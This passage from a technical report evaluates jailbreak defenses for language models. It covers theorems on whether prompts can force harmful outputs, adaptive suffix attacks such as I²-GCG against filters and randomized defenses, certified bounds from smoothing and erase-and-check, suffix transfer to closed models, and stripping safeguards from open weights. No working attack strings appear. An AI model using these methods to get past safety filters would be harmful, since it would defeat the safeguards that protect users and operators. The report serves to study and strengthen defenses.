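A related theorem covers systems that generate several responses and send the best-behaved one. Choosing among 100 responses lengthens the prompt as much as the 100-fold cut in the first row. Another theorem, which requires stronger assumptions, covers added safety prompts, where the attacker's text has to grow roughly in proportion to the safety prompt. With the constants measured for one behavior and a 10% chance of failure, a three-sentence safety prompt would raise the guaranteed length by about 7.4 sentences.

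Wolf and colleagues also tried the method on Llama-2-13B-Chat. They fine-tuned a copy to show an undesired behavior, sampled text from the copy and fed it to the original. The original began to imitate the copy after about three sentences, and the default Llama 2 safety prompt delayed this by about one more sentence.

They also found that $\beta$ was about five times as large after safety training as before. Safety training may make bad behavior rarer but easier to single out. If $\ln(1/\alpha)$ tripled while $\beta$ rose fivefold, the prompt needed would get shorter. Wolf and colleagues present this only as a conjecture.

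Assuming a mixture is weak, since any distribution can be split in two. The stronger assumptions are that the two sources stay distinguishable however much text came before, and that the bad source keeps behaving badly after every possible prompt. Nobody can extract these sources from a real model, so the experiments used a fine-tuned copy. They tested expressed attitudes, such as agreeableness and opposition to immigration, and the theorem applies only to the next sentence. Voicing an unpleasant opinion for one sentence is very different from giving pages of accurate dangerous instructions. The theorem also concerns only the model's own probabilities, so it doesn't cover a filter that blocks the prompt.

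The theorem does not settle whether a short suffix can succeed. The length it proves sufficient is two to seven sentences, or 40 to 140 tokens at about 20 tokens per sentence, while I²-GCG may add only 20 tokens. A shorter prompt may also work. The theorem also assumes the attacker can write the whole prompt, whereas a suffix attack has to keep the original request.

### Does every output have an input?

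A function is surjective if every possible output comes from at least one input. If a language model were surjective in the ordinary sense, every harmful text would be the output of some prompt, and no amount of training could change that.

Jiang and Haghtalab prove surjectivity for a component found in most modern language models. Each layer normalizes its input $x$, which limits its size, applies some function $f$ and adds the result back to $x$:

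$$g(x) = x + f(\text{LN}(x)).$$

Because the normalized input is bounded, $f(\text{LN}(x))$ is bounded too. In one dimension, $g(x) = x + f(\text{LN}(x))$ is therefore $x$ plus a bounded term, so it goes from minus infinity to plus infinity and, being continuous, takes every value between. In higher dimensions, an input $x$ produces the desired output $y$ if $x = y - f(\text{LN}(x))$. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such an $x$ exists, because the right-hand side maps a large enough ball into itself. Stacking surjective layers gives a surjective network, and this holds regardless of training because the proof requires only that $f$ is continuous.

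Jiang and Haghtalab chose input vectors that made GPT-2's last layer produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, which the model could not have seen in training.

But the researchers chose those input vectors directly. A user can submit only tokens, each with one fixed vector, and a chatbot writes its response one token at a time. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that surjectivity fails for this kind of generation even when the attacker chooses the vectors. Each layer adds only a bounded amount, so the final output at any position stays within a fixed distance of the input there. The first output becomes the next input, so the second output has to lie within that distance of the first, and some pairs of outputs can't be produced. They state that their theorems don't directly apply to GCG-type prompt attacks.

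Simple counting shows that a short suffix can't reach most long responses. With a fixed request, a deterministic system gives one response per suffix, so suffixes of 20 tokens from Llama-3's vocabulary can produce at most $10^{102}$ different responses, while there are about $10^{1532}$ sequences of 300 tokens. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, prove a more general limit that holds even if the attacker supplies arbitrary vectors instead of tokens, as long as the model computes with finite precision. The length of the longest responses a prompt can reach grows in proportion to the prompt's length, and past a threshold the reachable share of sequences shrinks exponentially.

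This doesn't help a defender much, because nearly all of those $10^{1532}$ sequences are gibberish and an attacker doesn't need one exact text when many wordings would do. Jiang and Haghtalab note that a model could fail to be surjective and still produce every harmful output. An attacker also doesn't need to know the harmful answer in advance, since forcing the model to open with an agreeable phrase is often enough.

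Experiments show more clearly than the theorems how much a few tokens can change a model's output. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) searched for short prompts that would make a chosen token the model's most likely next one. On passages from Wikipedia, prompts of at most 10 tokens could force the passage's true next token more than 97% of the time, and the 75 most likely tokens at least 85% of the time. Some of the least likely tokens needed four tokens or fewer. *Distribution Prompting* (Wang, Zhu and Shi, 2025) tried to produce whole probability distributions over the next token. This worked better for distributions that put nearly all the weight on one token, as a jailbreak needs, or spread it very evenly, than for those in between. Neither study tested a safety-trained model that was resisting a harmful request, and controlling one token is easier than controlling a response.

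### Theorems about filters and rewriting

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to show that some models can't be protected by a prompt filter that runs much faster than the model. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computing to open. The attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle inside a prompt that looks innocent. The model has time to open the puzzle and follow the request, but the filter doesn't, so it can't tell the prompt from a harmless one.

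The theorem shows that such a model exists. Ball and colleagues accept that the one they construct may behave in contrived ways, but they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have repeatedly turned into real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts. The time-lock argument can't account for the I²-GCG results, because those suffixes didn't hide anything behind a hard computation. The perplexity filter failed because the search had included it. The theorem also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals, so it doesn't cover detectors like JBShield.

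*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi et al., 2026) analyzes defenses that rewrite the prompt. As an illustration, prompts can be placed on a line, ordered by how harmful the model's response would be, with 0.5 as the limit. A rewriter that leaves safe prompts alone doesn't change the ones at 0.4, 0.49 and 0.499. If it is also continuous, meaning that similar prompts get similar rewrites, it can't jump at 0.5, so it leaves the prompt exactly at the limit unchanged. With further assumptions about how steeply harm rises past the limit, some prompts beyond it remain unsafe after rewriting. The proof is computer-checked.

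The result of Bhatt and colleagues covers few of the defenses in this report. It assumes a continuous defense that leaves harmless prompts unchanged, but text is discrete, a filter with a hard cut-off isn't continuous, and a safety prompt changes harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Bhatt and colleagues also explicitly exclude safety training and output filters. Their version for finite sets of prompts shows that a rewriter that makes every prompt safe must sometimes turn two different prompts into the same one, which isn't much of a problem if one of them is harmful.

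### The system that refuses everything

A program that answers every message with the same refusal is deterministic, and its worst-case robustness $W$ is 100% because $J(F(x')) = 1$ for every input $x'$.

Each impossibility theorem needs a condition that rules this program out. Wolf and colleagues require the bad source to have nonzero weight, and here its weight is zero. Ball and colleagues require the filter to accept innocent prompts with high probability. Bhatt and colleagues note that a rewriter could turn every prompt into one fixed safe prompt, but they exclude this because it would make the system useless. Jiang and Haghtalab exclude degenerate networks, such as one whose weights are all zero. The theorems about filters and rewriters limit how far a system can be both robust and useful.

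A robustness score means little without the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the defense blocks. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a defense with a 1% false refusal rate blocks about 100 harmless requests for every harmful one it could stop. *AlcaTRAz* warns that suppressing many responses can amount to a denial-of-service attack, and that its tests on harmless queries only partly capture this problem. The test set should include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because a defense may allow questions about cooking but block a nurse's question about overdoses.

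Refusing more prompts adds worst-case robustness only if the attacker can't escape the refusals by rewording, though. For example, a filter could scramble each prompt into a number by a fixed formula and block 99% of the possible numbers. Its false refusal rate would be 99%, but if an attacker had 500 different suffixes that break the model, the chance that at least one passes would be $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or more than 99%.

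Comparisons between defenses are fairer when each has the same false refusal rate. If one blocks 2% of harmless requests and another blocks 20%, the evaluator can adjust the defenses' cut-offs until both block 5%. The attacks then have to be rerun, because moving a cut-off changes which suffixes work.

### What determinism contributes

Determinism makes a weakness easier to expose but doesn't create it. A program that refuses every request is deterministic, yet no attack can make it comply. A less extreme example is an assistant that answers 200 approved questions, matched character for character, and refuses everything else. No rewording of a harmful request can get through unless the result is on the list, but the assistant also turns away anyone who phrases an approved question differently.

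More useful deterministic checks can also have proofs. Some image classifiers limit how much any small change to the picture can change their output, which certifies many of their decisions without random sampling. Erase-and-check, which runs a safety filter on shortened copies of a prompt, provides similar guarantees for text. Among the defenses without proofs, SecPO and MixAT are deterministic and kept much of their measured robustness, although neither has been tested against an attack as strong as I²-GCG.

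Determinism even helps a defender prove safety. Because each input has exactly one response, a request is proven safe within the attacker's budget if every permitted input is tested and none produces a harmful response. If the attacker may change only one token in a 20-token suffix, scoring every permitted input takes about nine hours on one chip, as estimated earlier for Llama-3, though generating and judging the full responses would take longer. With two tokens, there are about 3 trillion inputs, and scoring them on the same chip would take nearly 1,300 years. Nobody can check every input at the full budget of 20 tokens, but an attacker has to find only one that works.

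## Why do randomized defenses score higher, and what can be proved about any defense?

Randomized defenses score higher partly because noise damages the attacker's suffix and partly because it makes a good suffix hard to find. An attack that fails for the second reason is weak evidence about the worst case. A proof also covers inputs that no search would find. But the bounds researchers have proved so far are small or cover only text added to an otherwise unchanged request.

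Chen and colleagues ran I²-GCG with full knowledge of the defense against three randomized defenses. Two of them replace each token with probability 25%, one with a random token and the other with a mask symbol, and then another model repairs the text. The repair tends to restore the request, which reads like ordinary writing, but not a strange suffix. The third, SmoothLLM (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2025), makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, runs the model on all of them and returns a response that agrees with the majority.

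The table shows robustness measured on the same 50 requests and with the same 20-token budget used for the deterministic defenses, which scored 0% to 2%.

| Model | Random replacement | Random masking | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 82% | 86% | 62% |
| Llama-2-7B | 86% | 88% | 68% |
| Llama-3-8B | 82% | 80% | 64% |

### How noise obstructs the search

When I²-GCG picks the best of its 512 candidates against a randomized defense, it scores each one under different noise, so the winner may have the lowest loss only because of that noise. If all 512 candidates were equally good and the noise in each loss had a standard deviation of 0.5, the winner's loss would look about 1.5 lower than it really is, while a typical real gain might be 0.03 per step.

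An attacker can reduce the noise by averaging each candidate's loss over many random draws, but cutting it from 0.5 to 0.03 takes about 280 draws per candidate. The 100-step attack that took 11 minutes per request would then take about two days, not counting the time to repair the text. Chen and colleagues found that I²-GCG did not converge reliably on strongly randomized defenses within 1,000 steps, so they call the scores above loose upper bounds.

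Their results support this. For the deterministic defenses, including the defense in the search eliminated almost every refusal. For random masking on Vicuna-7B, robustness was 86% whether or not the search included the defense. In the other five combinations of a model with random masking or random replacement, including the defense lowered robustness by only 10 to 20 points. The black-box attack with worked examples beat the white-box search on Llama-3-8B as well as Vicuna-7B, leaving Llama-3-8B with 73% robustness under random replacement and 69% under masking. This also suggests that I²-GCG missed many successful attacks, although the worked examples aren't limited to 20 tokens.

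Some of the protection is real, because a successful suffix has to work in many damaged forms, and there may be fewer suffixes that do. At a 25% noise rate, an average of five out of 20 suffix tokens change, and all 20 survive only 0.3% of the time. Nobody has separated this effect from the effect of noise making the attacker's search harder. Chen and colleagues therefore warn against ranking randomized defenses by these scores. Masking scored higher than SmoothLLM, but they think the more likely reason is that masking adds more randomness and is harder to attack with current methods.

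Chen and colleagues also give an example that involves no search. Their masking-based detector, which classifies prompts as harmful or safe, labeled a harmful request as safe when it was followed by a short, ordinary sentence telling the model not to answer. Such a sentence fits within 20 tokens, so they argue that the detector's true worst-case robustness is far below the reported figures.

The example shows that a suffix can easily flip the detector's decision, but it doesn't show that the system would then produce anything harmful, because a model that reads the same prompt also reads the instruction not to answer. The detector may even be right, since the added sentence changed the user's request. The small difference between the informed and uninformed searches is better evidence that the scores for the whole system are loose.

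Other randomized defenses have faced easier tests. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) adds noise to the embeddings of the user's message and lets ten noisy runs vote on each of the first 20 tokens of the response. The paper tests this defense on attack prompts that came from a public collection and were not optimized against the noise.

### A guarantee that depends on the attacker

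Robey and colleagues report that SmoothLLM resists adaptive GCG attacks, though I²-GCG later succeeded against it on 32% to 38% of requests. SmoothLLM also has a mathematical guarantee, and the formal version in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) assumes that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning the attack always fails once at least $k$ of the suffix's characters have changed.

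Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on Llama-2 and Vicuna and found that attack success falls gradually instead of dropping to zero. For GCG suffixes on Llama-2, when the defense altered a run of $k$ consecutive characters, they fitted a success rate of $0.165\,e^{-0.112k} + 0.043$. This fitted rate stays above about 4% however many characters change.

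They replace the assumption with a weaker one, that an attack succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$ after $k$ or more changes. In one of their examples, a 240-character prompt ends in a 100-character suffix. SmoothLLM changes 24 characters, of which ten fall in the suffix on average. The chance that at least eight do is 86%. With $k = 8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, each copy is therefore safe with probability at least $0.95 \times 0.86 = 0.82$, and a vote among ten copies gives a safe result about 99.6% of the time.

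The weak point is $\varepsilon$, which the defender estimates from known attacks. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defense. An attacker who searched for suffixes that survive noise might raise $\varepsilon$ to 0.5, and the same formula would then guarantee a safe result only 45% of the time. The calculation predicts how well SmoothLLM will work against familiar suffixes, but it isn't a lower bound on worst-case robustness. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives another theoretical analysis, meant for any defense that smooths a model's behavior with noise.

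### Randomized smoothing as a knapsack problem

A guarantee against every attack can't assume anything about the suffix. Randomized smoothing, a method from image classification, relies only on known properties of the noise it adds. It has been the main source of robustness proofs for large neural networks because it treats the model as a black box.

Let $f$ be a detector that returns 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a safe one. The smoothed detector $g$ adds noise to a prompt $x$ many times and averages the answers:

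$$g(x) = \sum_z f(z)\, p(z \mid x),$$

where $p(z \mid x)$ is the probability that the noise turns $x$ into the text $z$. Write $p_A$ for the value of $g$ on the original harmful request. The system flags a prompt if $g$ is at least a threshold $\tau$. The question is how low $g$ can go when an attacker changes up to $d$ tokens, which turns $x$ into $x_{adv}$.

Nobody can check $f$ on every possible text, so the proof assumes the worst detector that would still score $p_A$ on the original request. Chen and colleagues treat the search for this detector as a knapsack problem, which means choosing what to pack in a bag of limited size. Each noisy text is an item whose weight is its probability before the attack and whose value is its probability after the attack. The worst detector flags the set of texts with total weight $p_A$ and the smallest total value. They find this set by sorting the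 texts by the ratio of value to weight and taking those with the lowest ratios until the weight reaches $p_A$.

Suppose that there are only four noisy texts and $p_A = 0.9$:

| Noisy text | Probability before the attack | Probability after the attack | Ratio | Share flagged by the worst detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | all |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.33 | all |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | half |
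| D | 0 | 0.5 | – | none |

Texts A and B use up 0.8 of the weight. Half of C supplies the remaining 0.1 and adds 0.2 to the value. The total value is $0 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3$, so the smoothed detector still flags at least 30% of the noisy copies after the attack. If the threshold is below 0.3, this attack can't evade the detector.

No method can prove a higher bound from $p_A$ alone, because the detector in the last column is consistent with everything the defender knows. The bound could be somewhat higher for yes-or-no detectors, which can't partly flag a text. Chen and colleagues also describe a solver for these detectors, but the number of texts makes it impractical, and they didn't use it in their experiments.

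### The masking bound

Suppose the attacker changes $d$ tokens and the defense masks each token with probability $\beta$. The noisy texts then fall into two groups.

In one group, the noise has masked all $d$ changed positions. This hides the attacker's changes, so each text has the same probability before and after the attack, and its ratio is 1. The total probability of this group is $\beta^d$. In the other group, at least one original token is still visible at a changed position. The attacked prompt no longer contains that token there, so it can never produce such a text, and the ratio is 0. This group has the remaining probability, $1 - \beta^d$.

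The worst detector fills its weight from the group with ratio 0 first, which adds nothing after the attack. Only what is left over has to come from the other group, where it counts in full. Therefore

$$p_{adv} \ge p_A - (1 - \beta^d),$$

where $p_{adv}$ is the lowest value that $g$ can take after the attack. If the right-hand side is negative, the bound says nothing.

Chen and colleagues use $\beta = 0.1$ and a threshold of $\tau = 4.6 \times 10^{-5}$ for attacks that may change tokens anywhere. Suppose the detector flags 99.9% of the noisy copies of a harmful request, so $p_A = 0.999$:

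| Tokens changed | $\beta^d$ | Guaranteed share still flagged | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.099 | yes |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.009 | yes |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0 | no |

The certified radius is therefore two tokens. For two changes, the guarantee exceeds the threshold almost 200 times over, and for three it vanishes. Solving the inequality for $d$ gives the general formula, in which the brackets mean rounding down:

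$$R = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1 - p_A + \tau)}{\log \beta} \right\rfloor.$$

Even a perfect detector with $p_A = 1$ has a guarantee of only $\beta^d$. With these settings, $\beta^4 = 0.0001$ is above the threshold and $\beta^5 = 0.00001$ is below it, so no prompt of any length can have a certified radius above four.

Random replacement has a similar bound with more groups. A replacement token can match the original by chance, so the possible texts before and after the attack overlap slightly more. Chen and colleagues prove that, at the noise rates they use, replacement certifies at least as large a radius as masking for the same $p_A$. The difference shrinks as the vocabulary grows, and with 50,257 tokens it rarely matters.

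### What the certificates cover

For each of the 50 AdvBench requests, Chen and colleagues used a 99% lower confidence limit on $p_A$, computed from a million noisy copies of the request. The detectors are ordinary language models instructed to label a request safe or unsafe. The table gives the average certified radius against changes anywhere in the prompt.

| Detector | Replacement (tokens) | Masking (tokens) | Replacement (characters) |
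|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.02 | 2.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.54 | 1.82 | 3.16 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.86 | 1.92 | 3.24 |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.02 | 1.00 | 2.25 |

AdvBench requests are short, and changing a few words can make them harmless. Chen and colleagues marked the smallest set of tokens in each request whose removal would eliminate the harmful meaning. By their estimate, the meaning survives an average of 2.12 arbitrary token changes, which is close to the GPT-4o detector's average radius of 2.02. They made these annotations themselves, once per request. The limit applies only to the meaning, so a detector's radius can exceed it. Using GPT-4o to repair masked text for the Llama-3-8B detector raised the average radius from 1.82 to 2.76, because GPT-4o could guess a harmful request from its context even after the key words were gone.

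The same reasoning explains the value of $p_A$ in the worked example. If a request's harm depends on three tokens, the noise masks all three in one copy out of 1,000. No detector should flag that copy, so a detector that judged every copy correctly would have $p_A = 0.999$ and a radius of two.

In longer requests, more tokens can change without altering the meaning, but the certified radius grows by less. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request up to five times in the same prompt, the estimated limit set by the meaning rose from 2.12 to 14.60 tokens. For masking on Llama-3-8B with $\beta = 0.1$, the average radius rose from 1.82 to only 3.88, close to the ceiling of four. A higher noise rate of 25% raises the ceiling to seven, and the average radius reached 6.84.

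The other headline figure, 6.41, comes from a different test with a Llama-3-8B detector and random replacement. The defense leaves the first ten tokens of the request unchanged, appends 20 copies of a padding string, and applies noise at a 25% rate to everything after the first ten tokens. The certificate covers an average of 6.41 token substitutions within that padded region. It does not show that the detector withstands a suffix of 6.41 tokens, because adding a suffix is an insertion and the proof covers only substitutions. Earlier drafts described this figure as a suffix length for GPT-4o, and summaries based on them may still do so.

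In this setting, more noise always gives a larger radius. The average radius rises to 11.47 at a 50% noise rate and becomes infinite at 100%. At 100%, the detector can read only the first ten tokens, so nothing after them can change its decision. It will therefore also flag a request that the rest of the message makes harmless.

Each certificate has up to a 1% chance of being wrong, because the estimate of $p_A$ comes from random samples. Chen and colleagues don't correct for the number of prompts. If the errors were independent and each had the full 1% chance, the chance of at least one wrong certificate among 50 would be about 40%.

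### Why the threshold has to be so low

A threshold of $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$ means that the system blocks a prompt if the detector flags about one in 22,000 of its noisy copies. A threshold of 0.5, as in image classification, or at least 0.1, would be more natural, but at 0.1 the average radius is zero for both masking and replacement.

Across the Vicuna, Llama-2 and GPT-4o detectors, the average masking radius falls from 1.64 at the chosen threshold to 1.15 at a threshold of 0.001, 0.89 at 0.01 and zero at 0.1. It is zero at 0.1 because, in the masking formula with $\beta = 0.1$, one changed token lowers the guarantee to $p_A - 0.9$. This reaches 0.1 only if $p_A$ is exactly 1, and a confidence limit from a finite sample is always below 1.

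Robustness is easier to prove for images than for text because a small change to an image leaves its noisy versions looking much the same. If one token of a text changes, the noisy versions of the original and changed texts overlap only when the noise hides that token. If three tokens change and the noise hides each with probability $\beta = 0.1$, the overlap is one in 1,000.

Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using harmless prompts from MTBench, a set of test questions for chatbots. They made 100,000 noisy copies of each prompt. If the detector flags none of them, its true false-alarm rate on that prompt is below $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$ with 99% confidence. Because they tuned the threshold on these same prompts, the result doesn't establish how often the system would block other harmless prompts. The system would block a harmless prompt even if the detector misjudged only one in 10,000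 of its noisy copies, which is a very low error rate by ordinary standards.

Running such a system would also take a lot of computation. If one in 22,000 copies of a prompt triggers the detector, the system has to check about 65,000 copies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one alarm. The certification experiments took Chen and colleagues about two weeks on eight data-center chips.

The low threshold is also why the certificates cover a detector rather than the chatbot's answer. The same mathematics works if $f$ returns 1 when the model's response to a noisy copy is safe, which makes $g$ the probability of a safe response. But an operator would want that probability to be at least 99%, and after one changed token, masking with $\beta = 0.1$ can guarantee at most 10%. A detector can work with a very small guarantee because the operator may treat a single alarm as decisive, even if alarms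 are rare.

If a system refuses everything the detector flags, a certificate for the detector protects the answer. But the certificate covers only requests that the detector already catches, and only against substitutions of a few tokens. It doesn't cover attacks that insert text or rewrite the whole request.

### A larger radius that doesn't follow

In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a much larger average radius of 14.6 tokens for Llama-3-8B. Their defense hides a random 30% of the tokens in the user's message, repeats this many times and takes a majority vote on whether to refuse. They also fine-tune the model on messages with hidden tokens so that it can handle the gaps.

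The reported radius doesn't follow from the mathematics. If an attacker changes one token, it remains in 70% of the noisy copies. The theorem is meant to hold for any model, including one that complies whenever it sees that token. Such a model would comply on 70% of the copies, and the vote would favor complying, so the defense can't guarantee robustness to even one changed token.

The proof leads to the same conclusion, because it requires the winning vote's lead to exceed $2 \times (1 - 0.3) = 1.4$, and the lead can't be more than 1. The theorem as printed requires only a lead above $1 - 2 \times 0.3 = 0.4$, but the proof doesn't support this weaker condition. Even the weaker condition couldn't produce an average of 14.6, because with 100,000 samples per prompt it would allow at most seven changed tokens.

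Cheng and colleagues also report that their defense cut GCG's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2%. That measurement doesn't depend on the proof, but noise may have obstructed GCG's search just as it obstructed I²-GCG's.

### Erase-and-check

A defense can have a provable guarantee without using random noise. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, which runs a safety filter on the whole prompt and on shortened versions of it. To defend against suffixes of up to 20 tokens, it erases the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 20. If the filter flags any of the 21 versions, the system blocks the prompt.

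Suppose an attacker adds a seven-token suffix to a harmful request. The version with the last seven tokens erased is the original request, so if the filter flags that request by itself, the system blocks the attack. The content of the suffix doesn't matter, and neither does the method that produced it. If $P$ is a request and $\alpha$ is any suffix of at most $d$ tokens, then

$$\text{erase-and-check}(P + \alpha) \ge \text{filter}(P),$$

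where 1 means harmful and 0 means safe. The share of unmodified harmful requests that the filter catches is therefore a lower bound on the share that the system blocks under any such attack.

Kumar and colleagues used two filters. Llama 2, instructed to classify prompts, caught 92% of 520 AdvBench requests. DistilBERT, a small language model that they trained to tell harmful prompts from safe ones, caught all 120 requests in its test set. With DistilBERT the whole procedure is deterministic, and its certified robustness on those 120 requests is 100%. Without the erasing step, a version of GCG aimed at the same classifier cut its detection rate to zero with a 12-token suffix.

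The proof assumes that the filter flags the original request, so it doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request until the filter misses it. That attacker doesn't need a suffix. The 100% detection rate was also measured on requests that resemble the training data, since both came from AdvBench. Even for such requests, catching 120 out of 120 is consistent with a miss rate of up to 2.5% at 95% confidence.

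The proof also treats the attacker's suffix as added tokens, but a real attacker sends text. If the first characters of the suffix merge with the last token of the request, as *sun* and *flower* merge into *sunflower*, erasing whole tokens never recovers the exact request. The filter will probably still flag a version with its last word missing, but the proof no longer guarantees it. An operator could fix this by erasing characters instead of tokens, which would require more checks.

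The main drawback is false refusals, because each shortened version gives the filter another chance to make a mistake. On harmless prompts written by ChatGPT, erase-and-check with up to 20 tokens erased passed 97% with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. If the errors were independent, a 3% false refusal rate over 21 checks would mean an error rate of about 0.15% per check. Kumar and colleagues didn't test harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones, where the filter would probably make more mistakes.

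The computation grows quickly when the attacker may add text elsewhere. To cover one block of up to 20 tokens inserted anywhere in a 30-token prompt, the system has to check about 400 versions. Llama 2's accuracy on harmless prompts dropped faster in this setting. DistilBERT still passed 98.3% of harmless prompts with up to 30 erased tokens, probably because its training included shortened versions of safe prompts. It took 0.3 seconds per prompt. If the attacker may scatter tokens throughout the prompt, the system has to check every combination of erased tokens. DistilBERT took 28 seconds per prompt to cover six scattered tokens.

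Kumar and colleagues also tested faster versions that have no proof. One checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts and caught more than 90% of GCG attacks with 20-token suffixes. Another repeatedly erases the token whose removal makes the prompt look most harmful, and it caught over 94%. But they optimized those suffixes against the classifier alone, so the results may overstate how well the faster versions would resist attacks aimed at them.

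A better filter can reduce accidental false refusals, but the guarantee makes others unavoidable. Suppose a teacher pastes a harmful request into a chatbot and adds, "Explain why a chatbot should refuse this." The question is harmless, but it begins with a request that the filter flags, followed by fewer than 20 tokens. Erase-and-check must block it because the guarantee covers every short suffix, including those that make the request harmless.

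## What does a score near zero say about attacks on deployed systems?

A score near zero shows that an attacker who has the model's weights and knows the defense can find inputs that break it, often within minutes. It doesn't show how often real attackers would succeed against a commercial service. Most of them lack the weights and have to guess at the defense. Some lack the skill or the time, and the service may ban others before they succeed. Even an attacker who gets past every safeguard may receive an answer that isn't useful for causing harm.

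### When attackers have the weights

All three models in the I²-GCG tests are open-weight, so anyone can download them. An attacker who runs a model on their own computer doesn't need a suffix, because they can leave out the safety prompt and the filter and strip out the safety training, which produces an "abliterated" model. According to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026), the London group Tech Against Terrorism tested 13 abliterated models on requests that a terrorist planning an attack might make, and all 13 failed. Its researchers found that people can strip the safeguards from leading models within three days. Only two of the 134 models in its survey passed, both provisionally, so attackers can also get such answers without abliteration.

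A white-box suffix is more useful for attacking someone else's copy of the model. Suppose a shop runs its customer assistant on Llama-3 behind a perplexity filter. An attacker can download the same model, build the same filter, search for a working suffix offline and send the shop only the finished prompt. The shop sees none of the failed attempts. This is close to the I²-GCG experiment, except that the attacker has to learn or guess the shop's hidden instructions and the filter's threshold. Extracting a harmful answer this way would be pointless, since the attacker's own copy would give the same one. The greater danger is prompt injection, where the attacker tries to make the assistant misuse its access to customer records.

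Closed products can contain public parts too. Several companies publish guard models, which are classifiers that check prompts or responses, and an operator may put one in front of a closed model. The attacker can then tune a prompt against the guard offline. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one of the company's monitors as "similar to gpt-oss-safeguard", a guard model whose weights OpenAI has published. It is unknown how well a prompt tuned on the public model would work against the private monitor, and the attacker would still have to get the closed model to comply.

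Weights can also leak. OpenAI encrypts the saved copies of Astra, restricts who can use them and monitors for theft. A thief could run the model without filters, logs or account bans, like someone who had downloaded an open model.

### Do suffixes carry over to closed models?

An attacker without the weights can search for a suffix on an open model and hope that it also works on a closed one, which is called transfer. Optimized suffixes mostly transfer poorly to recent closed models.

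Xu and colleagues optimized a single suffix on Vicuna-7B, using 25 requests, and then tested it on closed models. It succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model. It beat older attacks on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models, but its success rates there were low. The test set included the 25 requests used to optimize the suffix, so the 82% may be slightly too high.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) ran GCG on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tested the resulting suffixes on seven other models. They succeeded about 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models and mostly failed on the rest. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, where suffixes tuned to a single task worked 1.9% of the time and suffixes tuned to many tasks worked 7.7% of the time. The tests covered only 20 task pairs on which the attack had already worked against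 Qwen3-4B, so the success rate across all tasks would be lower.

Even a low success rate can add up over many attempts. If each suffix had an independent 1.9% chance of working, an attacker who tried 100 suffixes would have an 85% chance of at least one success. But suffixes from the same search method probably tend to fail together, and 100 nonsense strings from one account are easy to notice.

Even small changes to a model can stop a suffix from working. *Snare* (2026) fine-tuned open models to resist suffix searches and found almost no transfer between the original and fine-tuned versions in either direction. Transfer also depends on the source model. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen, which has weaker safety training, than Qwen's did on Llama. *Less Diverse, Less Safe*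 (2025) reports the same pattern for a different kind of attack prompt. Prompts that broke Llama-3.1-8B transferred best to closed models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the paper suggests that a resistant model forces the search to find stronger prompts. An evaluator estimating transfer risk should therefore take attacks from the most resistant open models.

The I²-GCG scores therefore don't measure success rates against closed chatbots. But attackers can use methods other than suffixes, and several of the adaptive attacks described earlier needed no access to the model's internals.

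### Which attacker should count?

Nasr and colleagues argue for judging a defense against an attacker who knows its design and has plenty of computing power, because they want to learn whether it works, not how hard it is to break. They accept that a system can be secure because breaking it would take more computing than current technology can deliver, as in cryptography. But they don't consider a defense secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in 24 hours. By that standard, the perplexity filter on Llama-3 fails badly, since an attack running on a single chip broke most of the test cases in little more than a day.

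This standard also guards against later surprises, because someone may get the model to repeat a secret safety prompt, and attacks improve, as they did against in-context defense on Llama-2.

A defense that scores near zero on this test may still stop most attackers. Chen and colleagues say their near-zero scores don't make the defenses useless, because practical attackers usually have less information. Some evidence supports this. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, a self-reminder cut the success rate of role-play and encoded requests by 40 points on both models tested, to 10% on Mistral-7B and 5% on Llama-3.1-8B. A similar defense scored 0% against I²-GCG. The self-reminder results are provisional, because the test used only 20 prompts per model and a judge with known defects, and nobody measured how many harmless requests the reminder blocked.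 But a reminder is very easy to add, so an operator has little reason to drop it just because an expert with the model's weights can beat it.

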